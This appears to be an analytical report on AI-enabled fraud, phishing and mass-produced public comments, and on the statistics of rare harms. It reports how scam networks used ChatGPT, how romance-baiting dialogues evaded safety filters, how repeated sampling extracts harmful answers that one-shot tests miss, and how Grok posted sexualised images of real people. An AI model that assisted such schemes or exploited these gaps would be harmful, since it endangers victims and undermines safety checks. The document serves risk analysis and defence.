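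A gang first has to find people who have money and might trust a stranger. A model can summarise what public web pages say about a person, but it doesn't give the gang a way to reach people. A network that OpenAI named Date Bait bought social media advertisements with text written by ChatGPT, and relied on the advertising platform to find Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI concluded that how a scam is distributed plays a significant part in its success, however much AI the scammers use.

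First contact is easier to automate, because a model can write a greeting in any major language and vary it for each recipient. In Date Bait, a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who clicked on the advertisements and sent them to the messaging service Telegram. But a gang also needs accounts that the platforms haven't banned. Gressel and colleagues report prices of $70 to $100 for the identity documents used for such accounts.

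Most of the labour goes into building trust. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on first contact and the weeks of friendly messages that followed, largely from scripts. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish the tone of messages and draft replies. None described a scam in which AI handled this stage alone. Date Bait came closer, since automated chat and human operators shared the conversations. When a victim asks for a video call, the gang needs face-swapping software or a real person.

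Senior staff take over when it is time to ask for large sums. Date Bait's "mentors" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims for larger and larger payments. Another network, which offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams, used it to make a fake bar association card for an invented lawyer. But the insiders said that gangs considered this stage too important to automate because one mistake could waste weeks of work, though that doesn't show that a model would fail.

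A language model helps least with laundering. It can keep financial records and translate messages to accomplices, but somebody has to control the bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that receives the money.

The networks also used ChatGPT for a good deal of office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, helped record workers' debts and fines, and wrote daily reports estimating how much each victim could still pay. At least one user who asked for tax advice listed their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that banned groups were adding AI to their existing workflows instead of building new ones around it. This suggests that AI has made old scams more efficient, although OpenAI sees only the groups that use its products and get caught.

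### When an attempt pays

On average, a scam attempt makes money when

success probability × takings > cost

Suppose one in 1,000 of a gang's scam attempts succeeds and brings in $500. Each attempt is then worth $0.50 on average. If an attempt takes $2 of a worker's time, the gang loses $1.50 on it. If a model does the same work for one cent, the gang gains $0.49. Over 100,000 attempts, with 100 victims in either case, the gang would lose $150,000 using workers but make $49,000 using a model.

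The break-even points show how many more people become worth approaching:

| Cost of an attempt | Success rate needed if each victim loses $500 | Takings needed if 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 in 250 | $2,000 |
| $0.01 | 1 in 50,000 | $10 |

At one cent, the gang can afford to pursue people who are much poorer or much more suspicious. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers currently drop targets who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts, because building trust takes so much labour. These people are partly safe because they aren't worth a worker's time, and cheaper conversation weakens that protection. It also makes new schemes viable, such as chatting with somebody for a week to get $20.

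Language models help bulk phishing less than they help romance scams. Before they existed, a criminal could already write one email and send it to a million addresses, so each message took almost no labour. A romance scammer can't send every victim the same messages, because each victim expects answers to what they have just written.

The drop from $2 to one cent is also only an illustration, and some gangs may have seen no drop. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. The researchers expect this to change as prices fall and police raid more compounds. Until then, cheap conversation presumably matters more to small groups without captive workers.

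Cheaper conversation doesn't reduce the costs that arise after a victim agrees to pay. Suppose laundering consumes 20% of the takings, and each success also requires $300 for an experienced scammer's time and a usable bank account. Then

profit per attempt = success probability × (0.8 × takings − $300) − cost of conversation

With the earlier numbers, an attempt that costs one cent now earns $0.09 (0.001 × $100 − $0.01) instead of $0.49. If the victim has less than $375, the amount in brackets is negative, and the scam loses money even when conversation is free. The $20 scheme therefore makes money only if the gang can also collect small sums cheaply, for instance through gift cards.

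A gang's capacity to launder payments also limits how many victims it can take. If it can process 20 payments a day and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it needs only 20,000 attempts a day. With ten times as many, it would find more willing victims than it could handle and would probably choose the richest, so the average loss could rise while the number of victims stayed the same.

In one FBI case, freezing a single account helped banks catch a second, larger fraud. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property received a fraudulent email with payment instructions and sent more than $1.3 million to the wrong account. The account's owner was a victim of a different scam, whose operators had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. The following month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account,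 and because of the earlier freeze the banks recognised the fraud and recalled the money.

In 2025 the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The frozen money equals only about 3% of all the losses reported that year. The team can act only if the victim notices quickly and the money can still be frozen. Victims lost $7.2 billion to investment scams involving cryptocurrency, and cryptocurrency payments are harder to reverse than bank transfers.

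### Seven days with a chatbot

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could build trust on its own. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a chatbot built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the other was a person from the lead researcher's university with six hours of training. Both followed a friendly, platonic plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

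The chatbot persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Volunteers also reported trusting the chatbot more and sent it most of their messages. One called the chatbot's companionship "almost addictive".

The result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Whether chance could explain the gap depends on how many people complied with both requests. A standard test for paired answers puts the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at about 3% if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the chatbot, and about 18% if none of them did. The requests also differed, since the chatbot recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app. Some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app.

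The human partners were not scammers either. They lacked months of practice and faced no threats for missing a quota, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot outperforms a professional. Ten of the 32 people who began the study left before the end. Those who stayed had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most targets of a real scam can ignore the first message. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Other differences could make real targets easier to deceive. Gressel and colleagues point out that their university volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, and that real scams last longer than a week.

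The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a chatbot can keep up a false friendship for seven days, which is the most labour-intensive part of the scam. It doesn't provide a success probability or takings for the formula.

The researchers then tested whether safety filters would flag such conversations. They had a model write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues that ended before anyone asked for money, and ran them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance dialogues, and those for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8%, also all for the wrong reasons. In one case it classified an affectionate joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. The difficulty is the same as with the fraudulent payment reminder, but here weeks of messages can pass without a suspicious sentence.

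### Personalised phishing at a university

The best controlled evidence on phishing comes from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues' *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. If a web search for an employee's email address found public information, language models could summarise it and use it to write that person a personalised email, such as an invitation to a relevant conference. The models ran on the researchers' own hardware and were less capable than the leading commercial ones.

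| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by the lead researcher's institute, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches a comparison with the human-written generic email. Both figures probably overstate the gain, because everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, while most recipients of generic emails had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, in groups of about 100 split by email and amount of information. Click rates in these groups ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, with a simple average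 of just under 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation less than doubled the rate, though the groups were small.

More information about a person didn't make the AI-personalised emails more effective. Among people with the most material online, 6.3% clicked, compared with 12.7% of those with the least. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that would have made an email convincing.

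The AI-personalised emails cost about three cents each. The researcher who wrote 100 by hand took seven minutes on each, which costs about $2.33 at a wage of $20 an hour. At the click rates each achieved, that is roughly 30 cents per click for AI and $9.60 for the researcher. Generic emails cost about one cent per click at the 2023 price of text, so they remain the cheapest option when addresses are unlimited. Personalisation is worth paying for when the criminal has a limited list. With 1,000 addresses, spending $30 on personalised emails gets about 100 clicks, compared with about 40 from generic ones.

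The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through. That may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it, but a real campaign would become easier to detect over time as it reused senders and web addresses. The study also didn't measure how many people who clicked would have gone on to enter a password or lose money.

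A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human writers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported that 54% of recipients clicked on both fully automated personalised emails and emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. But the experiment divided 101 people among four groups, so one click changes a group's result by about four percentage points. The larger study is better evidence about the gain from AI personalisation, but its human benchmark is weaker because it depends on one researcher and 100 recipients.

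### What the FBI's $893 million measures

The FBI classed 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025, about 2% of all complaints. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the reported total. The FBI applies the label to any complaint containing a reference to AI, so a complaint about a fake "AI trading" scheme would count even if the scammers never used AI. The label also covers cloned voices and fake celebrity videos, so only part of the $893 million involves language models.

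| Type of complaint, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10 million | $216 million | 4.8% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |

Even the breakdown is incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint exactly one crime type, so the AI-related complaints in its full list should add up to 22,364, but they add up to 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. The remaining 8,868 complaints and $95 million have no type in the breakdown.

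Victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. If a worker pastes a reply from ChatGPT into WhatsApp, the victim sees an ordinary message from a friend. In the week-long experiment, some volunteers briefly suspected the chatbot, but nearly all of them decided it was human. 20 of the 22 correctly identified the AI, but only after the researchers told them that one of their two partners was AI. Many victims don't even know about the fraud. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were caught up in a cryptocurrency investment scam, and 78% of them had been unaware of it.

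The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap alone can't show this because it would look the same if most investment scams used no AI. The interviews are better evidence of an undercount, since every recent insider reported using ChatGPT daily. But these insiders all came from one region and one kind of scam, so their answers aren't enough to calculate a corrected total.

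AI can also be involved in losses it didn't cause. Suppose a gang steals $10 million a year, starts using ChatGPT for translation, and steals $11 million the next year. If nothing else changed, AI was involved in all $11 million of the losses but caused only $1 million, and only that $1 million counts towards marginal risk. Because the $893 million has errors in both directions, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

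Between 2023 and 2025, complaints of investment fraud rose from 39,570 to 72,984, while complaints of phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 to 191,561. This is roughly what one would expect if cheaper conversation helped long scams more than bulk messages, but the growth of scam compounds, the price of cryptocurrency or changes in what people report could also have produced this pattern.

OpenAI's figures for the networks it banned come mainly from what the scammers typed. Date Bait may have been dealing with hundreds of victims at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and supervisors and workers both have reasons to exaggerate.

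People use the same models to protect themselves, which could offset some of the harm. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them. That ratio doesn't measure the money lost or saved. A person who asks about a suspicious text message may avoid one loss, whereas a scammer can send one translated script to hundreds of people. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises, and it may miss a scammer's request to translate a friendly message into Indonesian.

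## Mass-produced text and the institutions that relied on writing being costly

Unlike a scammer's message, which works only if the victim believes something false, a letter to a regulator can do harm even if every word in it is true, because officials learn something from the fact that a person took the trouble to write. A two-page objection suggests the sender cares about the matter, and a well-argued one suggests they understand it. Both inferences depend on writing taking effort. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the California state senator Christopher Cabaldon says that public engagement was set up with "some friction, some effort, needed to demonstrate your opinion". Language models remove most of that effort, so officials receive more text and learn less from each piece.

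### What a letter used to prove

Economists call a costly action a signal if only some people find it worth the cost. Let c be the cost of writing a letter, including the writer's time, and v what being heard is worth to the writer. A person writes if v is greater than c. A letter then separates people who care a great deal from people who hardly care, as long as

v (hardly care) < c < v (care a great deal)

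Suppose a town proposes to close a road. Being heard is worth $60 to each of 1,000 residents who use the road daily, and $2 to each of 50,000 others. A decent letter takes two hours to write, which costs $40 if a resident's time is worth $20 an hour. Only the daily users write, so the council receives 1,000 letters and correctly infers that 1,000 people have a strong interest.

Now a chatbot cuts the work to one minute, or about 33 cents. All 51,000 residents have a reason to write, so only 2% of the letters come from daily users. Nobody has lied, and a content filter would not flag any single letter. But a council that still treats each letter as a sign of strong feeling will overestimate how many residents feel strongly by a factor of about 50. The daily users can't distinguish themselves by writing better letters, because the chatbot writes good letters for everyone.

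The council also has to read the letters. At five minutes each, 1,000 letters take 83 hours and 51,000 take 4,250 hours, more than two years of work for one employee.

Even before chatbots, anyone could sign a petition or forward a form letter in seconds. Officials have long discounted both, partly because identical wording shows how little work each sender did. A model can hide the low effort by giving each sender a different letter. It can also write in the name of people who never asked it to. In that case v does not matter, because whoever runs the campaign bears the cost and the supposed sender may know nothing about it.

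### More than 20,000 emails to an air regulator

In 2020 the GPT-3 paper listed abuse of governmental processes as one of six misuses of language models. The best-known suspected case since then involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, the rules set manufacturers a target of 30% zero-emission sales in 2027, rising to 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $50 or $100 for each gas appliance within the targets and up to $500 for each one beyond them. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,490 premature deaths.

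Before the vote, an agency that usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5, then voted 7 to 4 to consider milder options.

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company CiviClick to produce the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described the campaign in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections. Klink said he needed "real emails from real voters" quickly. Clevinger said the company had approached more than half a million people and sent personalised messages, whereas most platforms send standard form letters. When the district amended the rules halfway through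 the campaign, they ran a second round, which Klink said produced three times as many emails as the first.

If every email was genuine, about 4% of the people CiviClick approached agreed to send one, and the senders were roughly one in 850 of the district's residents. The company also chose whom to approach. The board would therefore have learned little about what most residents wanted, even from an honest campaign.

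### What five replies can show

The district's staff had their own reasons to suspect the emails. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that the district had written. Several that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent them or let someone else do so. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

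Three out of five is 60%, but five replies are too few to estimate a share of 20,000. Even if the five were a random draw from all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who had not consented would be about 15% to 95%. With a hundred replies split the same way, it would be about 50% to 70%. The five were probably not a random draw, because people who discover a letter they never wrote have more reason to answer than people who remember sending one, although they may also mistake the agency's question for spam. If all five answered correctly, at least 3 and at most 170 of the 172 had not consented. The district said it could not reach a definitive conclusion.

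A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, also contacted people on the list. He reached four, and all denied sending an email, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026). Their denials add to the suspicion, but the sample is just as small and was collected by an interested party.

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Some of the people who denied sending emails might have pressed a button on an advocacy website and forgotten about it. If so, the company didn't impersonate them, but sending the emails took so little effort that they didn't remember doing it.

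It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform" and advertises AI help with drafting letters. Clevinger told Takemura that his company had not used those tools in this campaign, which the Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer doubts. The air district never concluded that AI had written the emails. But *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill that followed the affair, quotes a coalition of cities and counties as writing that a consultant "used AI tools to generate twenty thousand emails". The coalition also wrote that "many" people told the district they had not signed the emails, though the district had heard this from only three people.

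It is even harder to establish how the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said CiviClick's work had made the ultimate difference, though he said so in a sponsored article about the campaign. The board was also under other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles publicly threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. Board members with doubts cited the cost to households and the strain on the power grid. Holly Mitchell, a member who supported the rules, said afterwards that industry lobbying had already heavily weakened the proposal. Two of the seven opponents would have had to change sides for the rules to win a majority, and the public record does not show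 whether the emails swayed two members.

### How the campaign became public

Klink and Clevinger told the trade press about their success in August 2025, but the possible impersonation became public only on February 17, 2026, through a *Los Angeles Times* report based on the district's records. Government Technology republished the report as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The following month, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to a Sierra Club statement in CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. (An "astroturf" campaign is a fake grassroots movement.) The officials also cited a second campaign, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a newspaper had confirmed that at least ten emails were sent in people's names without their consent.

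Senator Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 one day after the newspaper report, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" took part in a government process. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation.

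The law might not have helped in the case that inspired it. If Clevinger is right that the campaign used no AI, the ban would not apply even to emails sent without consent, though other laws might. If AI did help, and 20,000 residents each approved one email, no resident exceeded an ordinary volume, and the law limits what each person may do but not the total. The law also lets agencies use verification tools to check for AI, but the committee's analysis describes those tools as detecting AI-made sound, images and video, so they may not help with emails.

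### The same loss in other institutions

Fake comments on a far larger scale predate chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers, and investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. A single college student had submitted millions of them. New York's attorney general fined several companies that had impersonated millions of people. This is the best evidence that language models add only a modest risk, since anyone willing to steal names could already flood an agency with comments. But models can vary the wording, which makes such a flood harder to spot.

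More recent reports come from several places, though few contain figures. *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026) reports that researchers who studied a consultation on banning disposable vapes called it the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (SEJ, 2026) reports that officials in several communities have received large numbers of apparently fake comments opposing renewable energy.

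British planning offices may face a flood of comments from real people. Hannah and Paul George, who live in Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours on the planning system opposing the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. They then built a service called Objector, which scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes the letter "in minutes". Finding a valid ground used to require time or expertise, so a letter that cited the right policy was evidence of one or the other. Experts have warned that such services could bring the planning system to a halt. Yet a resident who uses one to make a sound objection isn't misusing it, and may be getting help that only people with lawyers had before.

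Complaints to government agencies raise the same difficulty. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, and attributes the rise to ordinary people using AI to write them. The bureau's staff have to deal with all of these complaints, though some of the new ones are presumably justified and were once too tedious to file. A count of complaints also can't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

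Text can also lose its value as a sign of competence. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a $440,000 report with AI-generated references to works that do not exist, and had to refund part of its fee. Readers normally take a list of references to mean that somebody has looked at the evidence, and few clients check every entry. This was presumably carelessness rather than misuse, but a client who wants that assurance now has to pay somebody to check the references.

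### Sexual images of real people

Some mass-produced content harms people without deceiving anyone or overloading an institution. In early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in reply. Some of the pictures showed children. xAI first restricted image requests on X to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. The women were humiliated even though everyone who saw the requests knew the pictures were fake, so a "made with AI" label would not have helped them. Before release, a tester with a photograph and a one-line request could have checked for this misuse in minutes. The large AI companies' safety frameworks set release thresholds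 only for harms such as mass deaths, which leaves sexual images to each company's usage policy. That is a choice about priorities, and a company could choose differently without a new testing method.

### Why a test of the model misses the overload

The risk of overloading an institution is much harder to detect in a test, because the harm doesn't come from any single output. For example, the harm done by a thousand polite objections to a gas appliance rule depends on whether the named senders agreed and how many letters the recipient can read.

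That last number can make the harm appear suddenly. Suppose an office can process 100 complaints a day and receives 90. A new writing tool raises that to 99, a 10% increase, and nobody outside the office notices. Another 10% increase brings it to about 109. Nine complaints a day then go unread, and after 250 working days the backlog is 2,250, more than a month's work. Both increases consisted of the same kind of text from the same model, but only the second created a backlog. To predict when a backlog will start, a developer would need to know the spare capacity of every office that accepts letters, and the developer's model is only one of many that people use to write those letters.

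After releasing a chatbot, the company that runs it could look for mass production. It would notice a single account requesting 20,000 letters, much as Anthropic noticed a network of spam accounts. It would have more trouble detecting 20,000 residents who each request one letter, and it shouldn't stop them.

### Putting the cost back

Institutions can respond by making submissions take effort again, which doesn't require them to detect AI or foresee every kind of text that might arrive. If anyone was impersonated in the CiviClick case, an identity check would have exposed it far more reliably than the 172 enquiries made afterwards. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, US federal agencies have no duty to verify who sends them comments, though the House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require proof that each electronic comment comes from a person. The Southern California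 district has considered a secure portal and human verification for all comments.

Identity checks can prove that a real person agreed to send a message, but not that the person cares about it. They also take away some of the honest sender's privacy. Californians may comment at local meetings without giving their names or addresses, or under an alias. Oakland Privacy, which opposed SB 1159, argued that agencies would probably have to violate commenters' privacy to tell real participation from fake. A tenant who wants to criticise a landlord, or an employee who wants to report on an industry, may stay silent if the agency insists on a name. Kelly Hickler, a planner who advises on public engagement, suggests asking only for a small detail, such as a postal code. That would deter few honest people, but it would do little to stop an advocacy firm whose database already includes addresses.

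A fee restores the signal more directly. In the road example, a $5 charge would keep out the 50,000 residents who value being heard at $2 and admit the 1,000 who value it at $60. But people also differ in wealth, so the charge would exclude some daily users who are short of money. It would hardly deter a well-funded campaign that found a way to pay for its supporters. Sending 20,000 emails at $5 each would cost $100,000, whereas the smallest fee in the proposed rules, $50 per water heater, would have cost manufacturers $50 million on a million heaters.

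Limits on the number of submissions work well against one person who sends thousands, but they also hurt the few who have a good reason to send many. The First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group that opposed SB 1159, gives the example of a researcher who asks every agency in California for the same records in order to compare them.

An agency could also give more weight to people who appear in person, as most public bodies once did. More than 200 people spoke at the June 2025 meeting, in the room or online, and nobody doubts that they were real. But whether people attend depends on how much free time they have as well as how much they care. Hickler points out that online comments brought in people with children to look after, shift work or disabilities. If being heard is worth $60 to a nurse on night shifts but attending would cost her $100 in lost sleep and wages, she stays at home,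 and the council wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind. A return to participation that takes this much effort would exclude her again.

Agencies can avoid some of these trade-offs by no longer treating the number of letters as evidence. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former federal officials, notes that the US Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and puts more weight on the substance of distinct arguments. An agency that follows this principle gains nothing from the 20,000th email repeating a point about the price of water heaters, and loses only the time it takes to recognise the repetition. Software, including language models, can help group similar comments. The principle is harder to apply on a board like the one in Southern California, where some members hold elected office and have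 good reason to care how many voters are angry. They could get a better answer by surveying a few hundred randomly chosen residents, which costs money but doesn't depend on who chooses to write.

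## What tests and quiet periods can prove about rare harms

Safety tests can miss rare harms for the same reason that a survey of a few hundred residents would probably miss a view held by only one in 10,000. Developers may try a model on a few thousand requests before release, but afterwards the public sends it millions a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that use on that scale can bring out behaviour that nobody saw during development.

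A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on how often a model fails, and so does a quiet period, a stretch of use with no known serious incident. That limit is usually higher than people expect, and it covers only failures that somebody would recognise, on requests like those in the sample. It doesn't limit how much harm each failure does.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose a model fails on a share p of requests and a tester tries n of them, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

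(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 100, this comes to 37%, so a model that fails once in 100 requests passes the test more than a third of the time. To get an upper limit, the tester asks how large p could be before a clean result would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. A model that failed more often than that would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But if the public sends the model 10 million similar requests a day, the test result is consistent with up to 30,000 failures a day.

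*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight public sets of test requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, AdvBench has 520, and the largest set has 2,100.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could remain in 10 million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 313 | 0.95% | 95,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 57,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
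| 2,100 | 0.14% | 14,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

If a model fails on one request in 1,000, it has a 73% chance of passing all 313 StrongREJECT requests. A tester needs about 3,000 requests to get that chance below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the model fails no more than once a day in public use would take 30 million requests, as many as the public sends in three days.

The limit applies only to requests similar to those tested, and these test sets consist of harmful requests. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, 10 million requests a day include 10,000 harmful ones, and 1,000 clean trials are consistent with 30 failures a day instead of 30,000. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of requests in the same way, and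 repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure, the broadest of which includes gibberish.

Most tests ask each question once, but a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put each StrongREJECT request to each of five open-weight models 10,000 times, without any tricks to get around refusals. One request asks how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 tries, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. A fraudster who is refused can ask again, so a test that asks each question once doesn't measure what a persistent user can get.

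### Quiet years

The rule of three also applies to quiet periods. If serious incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. The upper limit after T quiet years is therefore about 3 ÷ T incidents a year.

ChatGPT has been public for about four years. Suppose nobody has used a language model to cause some particular kind of catastrophe in that time. The 95% upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes is then 0.75 a year, or three every four years. A regulator relying only on the quiet record would need 300 years without one to show that they happen less than once a century.

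Even the weak limit assumes that the rate stayed constant, but for most of those four years models were much less capable than today's. It also assumes that people notice every incident. Everybody would notice a catastrophe, but if investigators notice only one serious fraud in five, the limit on the true rate is five times as high.

### The chance that the next incident is of a new kind

Neither calculation deals with kinds of misuse that are missing from the list. For those, statisticians have a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In its simplest form, the Good–Turing estimate is

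chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of incidents

Suppose an analyst has a file of 200 incidents, and 14 kinds of misuse appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next incident is of a kind not in the file is about 14 ÷ 200, or 7%.

The analyst can see why by taking out one incident at a time and looking for its kind among the other 199. Fourteen of the 200 incidents have no match, so each of those would have been a new kind if it had come last. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the kinds that haven't appeared yet, which makes the method unusually useful here.

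The 7% is an estimate of the share of future incidents that will be of a kind not yet seen. It doesn't show how many such kinds there are, since one fairly common kind or a hundred very rare ones could account for it. The figure is also rough, because another 200 incidents from the same source might easily have contained 8 or 20 kinds seen only once.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. If broader categories absorbed 10 of the 14 kinds seen only once, it would drop to 2%. Collections of incidents come largely from the press, so the 7% applies to the next incident that reporters find, which may differ a good deal from the next one that happens.

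The estimate counts incidents without measuring how much harm each one does. An analyst can accept the 7% that are new if they do little harm, but those incidents could also do most of the harm.

### One loss in 1,000

Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs $10 million and all the others cost $1,000. The average loss is

0.001 × $10,000,000 + 0.999 × $1,000 ≈ $11,000

An analyst who studies 100 incidents has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing the costly kind. The sample average is then $1,000, which is too low by a factor of 11. With one costly incident in the sample, the average rises to about $101,000, which is too high by a factor of nine, and more than one raises it further, so no sample of 100 can give an average close to the true one.

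More data improves the estimate, but slowly. A sample of about 3,000 incidents has a 95% chance of including at least one costly case. The analyst needs about 100 costly cases, and therefore about 100,000 incidents, to get an average that is usually within a fifth of the true value.

Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, very large cases account for much of the total. A quiet period is weak evidence about them because most periods will be quiet anyway. If 100 such incidents happen each year, about nine years in ten will have low losses, so someone who judges by last year's losses will usually be falsely reassured.

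The example is also easier than many real problems because it has a known maximum. Suppose instead that one loss in 10 is at least $10,000, one in 100 at least $100,000, one in 1,000 at least $1 million, and so on without end. Each step makes losses ten times larger and ten times rarer, so each adds the same amount to the average, about $2,300, and the average grows without limit. Real losses do have a maximum, because the amount of money that can be stolen is finite, but a small sample doesn't show what it is.

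The pattern of fraud losses may not be this extreme. But a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to one fraudulent account, about 49 times the average reported loss from business email compromise. Accurate averages for ordinary cases would not have prepared the city for a fraud that large.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures can't distinguish a refused request that might work on the hundredth try from one that might work on the billionth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this difference to predict failures before any had happened.

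They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a poison. If users send n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one bad answer is

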